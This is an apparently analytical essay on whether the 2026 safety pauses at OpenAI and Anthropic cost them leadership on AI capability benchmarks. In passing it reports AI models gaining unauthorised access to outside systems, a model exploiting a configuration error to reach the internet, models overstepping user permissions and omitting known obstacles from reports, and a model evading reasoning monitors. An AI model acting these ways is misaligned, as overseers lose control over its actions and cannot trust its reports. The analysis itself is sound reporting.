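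Before its pause, OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic, and afterwards it was slightly ahead. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 Pro had been less than a point behind Claude Fable 5, and by 16 September GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic had held first place for about twelve weeks before OpenAI overtook it.

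The pause may still have slowed progress. The frontier advances about 14 points a year on this index, so a two-week halt would lose about half a point, and a halt of five and a half weeks about a point and a half. Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so a loss that small would not be detectable. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure.

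OpenAI also slowed down partly because Astra was unusually capable. A company that pauses just before a large advance tends to look strong afterwards, however much the pause set it back.

The permanent safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI now runs software that monitors its models' internal activity and sends anything suspicious to other AI systems for investigation. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20% more computing power on the work it covers. If the monitoring covered all of its research, OpenAI would lose just under a month of its lead, once, by the Institute for Progress's conversion of 3.25 months for each doubling of computing power. By Gan's rule, research would run about 9% slower, losing about a month of progress every year, twice as much as in a complete two-week halt. The actual loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only some of the work.

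### Anthropic's summer

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. But in mid-August, days before OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them.

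On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The next day it released Claude Fable 5.1, which scored between one and two points higher than Fable 5 on the ECI. The partial pause could easily have lowered Fable 5.1's score by a fraction of a point, which that comparison would not show.

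The most disruptive interruption came from US export controls, not from Anthropic's own safety choice. Nolan reported that Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 completely for several weeks in June or July to comply with the controls. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June and was available again by 29 July, so the suspension lasted about seven weeks at most. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because they thought the model had similar capabilities.

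The ECI measures capability regardless of access, so Fable 5 kept first place while customers couldn't use it. They could switch to GPT-5.5 Pro, which was less than a point behind. Anthropic therefore probably lost sales but not much of its technical lead, provided its own researchers could keep working. The suspension also stopped followers from distilling Fable 5, but it lasted only a few weeks, which is too short for any effect on their models to show.

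### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company assigned teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. OpenAI didn't disclose the restart until 23 October, so rivals would have had to guess for three weeks whether it was still paused.

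In late September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model wasn't good enough at staying within the scope and permissions users gave it, or at telling them what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled model was due.

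The cancelled release affected only the top of OpenAI's range, because the company still had other new models to sell. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol a score of 55 on its Intelligence Index, two points below GPT-6 Astra, and found that it cost about a fifth as much per task.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may still have kept OpenAI out of first place on that index for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra had 57, so GPT-6.1 Astra needed to beat its predecessor by only two points to take the lead. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by five. If GPT-6.1 Astra had made even half of that gain, OpenAI would probably have led from that model's release until early November, when Google and then Anthropic released stronger models. This is the clearest case of a leader losing its place because of a safety decision, although nobody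 outside OpenAI knows how the withheld model would have scored.

It is unclear how much the delay improved safety. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.1 Astra would be a fairer comparison, because the delay may have kept a worse model from the public.

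Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had pushed back its stock-market listing until next year, while Anthropic was days away from its own. A delayed listing could be a cost of slowing down, but Bloomberg did not attribute the delay to the pauses or the cancelled release.

### Who gained and lost places

The table shows each company's best score on the two main indices. Epoch's scores can't be compared with those of Artificial Analysis.

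| Date in 2026 | Index | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September, before GPT-6 Astra | ECI | 161.7 | 162.5 | 155 to 157.5 | 157.3 (Kimi K3) |
| 16 September | ECI | 166 | 164 | Not available | Not available |
| 27 October | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 57 | 58 | 50 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| After 17 November | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 62 | 65 | 58 to 62 | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

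Nearly all the models in the first row had come out by the end of July, so that row roughly shows where the companies stood when OpenAI paused. Google's November range is an inference. PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon, so Gemini must have scored at least as high as Opus 5.5. It can't have scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second on 17 November.

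OpenAI was tied for first on the Intelligence Index on 9 September, fell to second in October and third in early November, and returned to second on 17 November. It was third for three weeks at most. Google led for less than two weeks, whichever release date for Gemini 4 Carbon is right. TecAdmin dates Carbon to 10 November, the day after Fable 5.2, but PYMNTS and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* both place Carbon before Fable 5.2.

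Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the ECI in November (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). OpenAI came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index only at its most expensive setting, and the leading models tie at 62 one setting down (thezvi, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

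Chinese developers didn't overtake anyone overall during the pauses. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 points behind OpenAI's best model in October and 15 behind in late November. It had October's best score on one test, 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. On HLE-Diamond, a collection of very hard questions, it scored 37% to Opus 5.5's 68%.

A Chinese ranking shows a similar order, which American bias can't explain. In SuperCLUE's November tests, Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.6, GPT-6.1 Sol 71.8, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.5 and DeepSeek's best model 59.0, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026).

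On Arena, where users vote on answers, the gap was smaller but just as steady. IT之家 reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 39 points behind the leader in the week to 15 November, and it was still 39 points behind two weeks later. At that gap, the leader would win about 56% of match-ups between the two. No OpenAI model was in the overall top ten in either week.

### Why the evidence is weak

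A proper test would compare a company that paused with a similar company that didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in August, so neither can serve as the comparison for the other. Google is not known to have paused, and it went from eight points behind Anthropic on 27 October to first place within two weeks. Its rivals' slowdowns could explain that gain, but Google has also taken the lead when no rival had paused, and the lead normally changes hands every few months.

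Changes to the Intelligence Index also affect the measured gap. Artificial Analysis revised the index on 4 and 7 September, according to the changelog in *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, and launched version 5 on 27 October. The switch to version 5 alone widened the gap to the best open-weight model by nine points, more than the five points OpenAI gained between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

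The Chinese developers' failure to catch up has other possible explanations. The US tightened its rules on renting chips in the same autumn, and American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Either change could have slowed the Chinese developers enough to hide any ground they gained from OpenAI's pauses. It is also possible that the pauses barely reduced the Americans' lead and that the rules have had little effect so far.

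Most importantly, followers never ran out of new American models to learn from. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, just after the summer pauses. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, while OpenAI was dealing with its second incident. Followers that relied on diffusion could therefore carry on as before. This means the 2026 pauses can't show whether followers slow down when the leaders stop giving them new things to copy. That is the most important assumption about a halt of six months or more.
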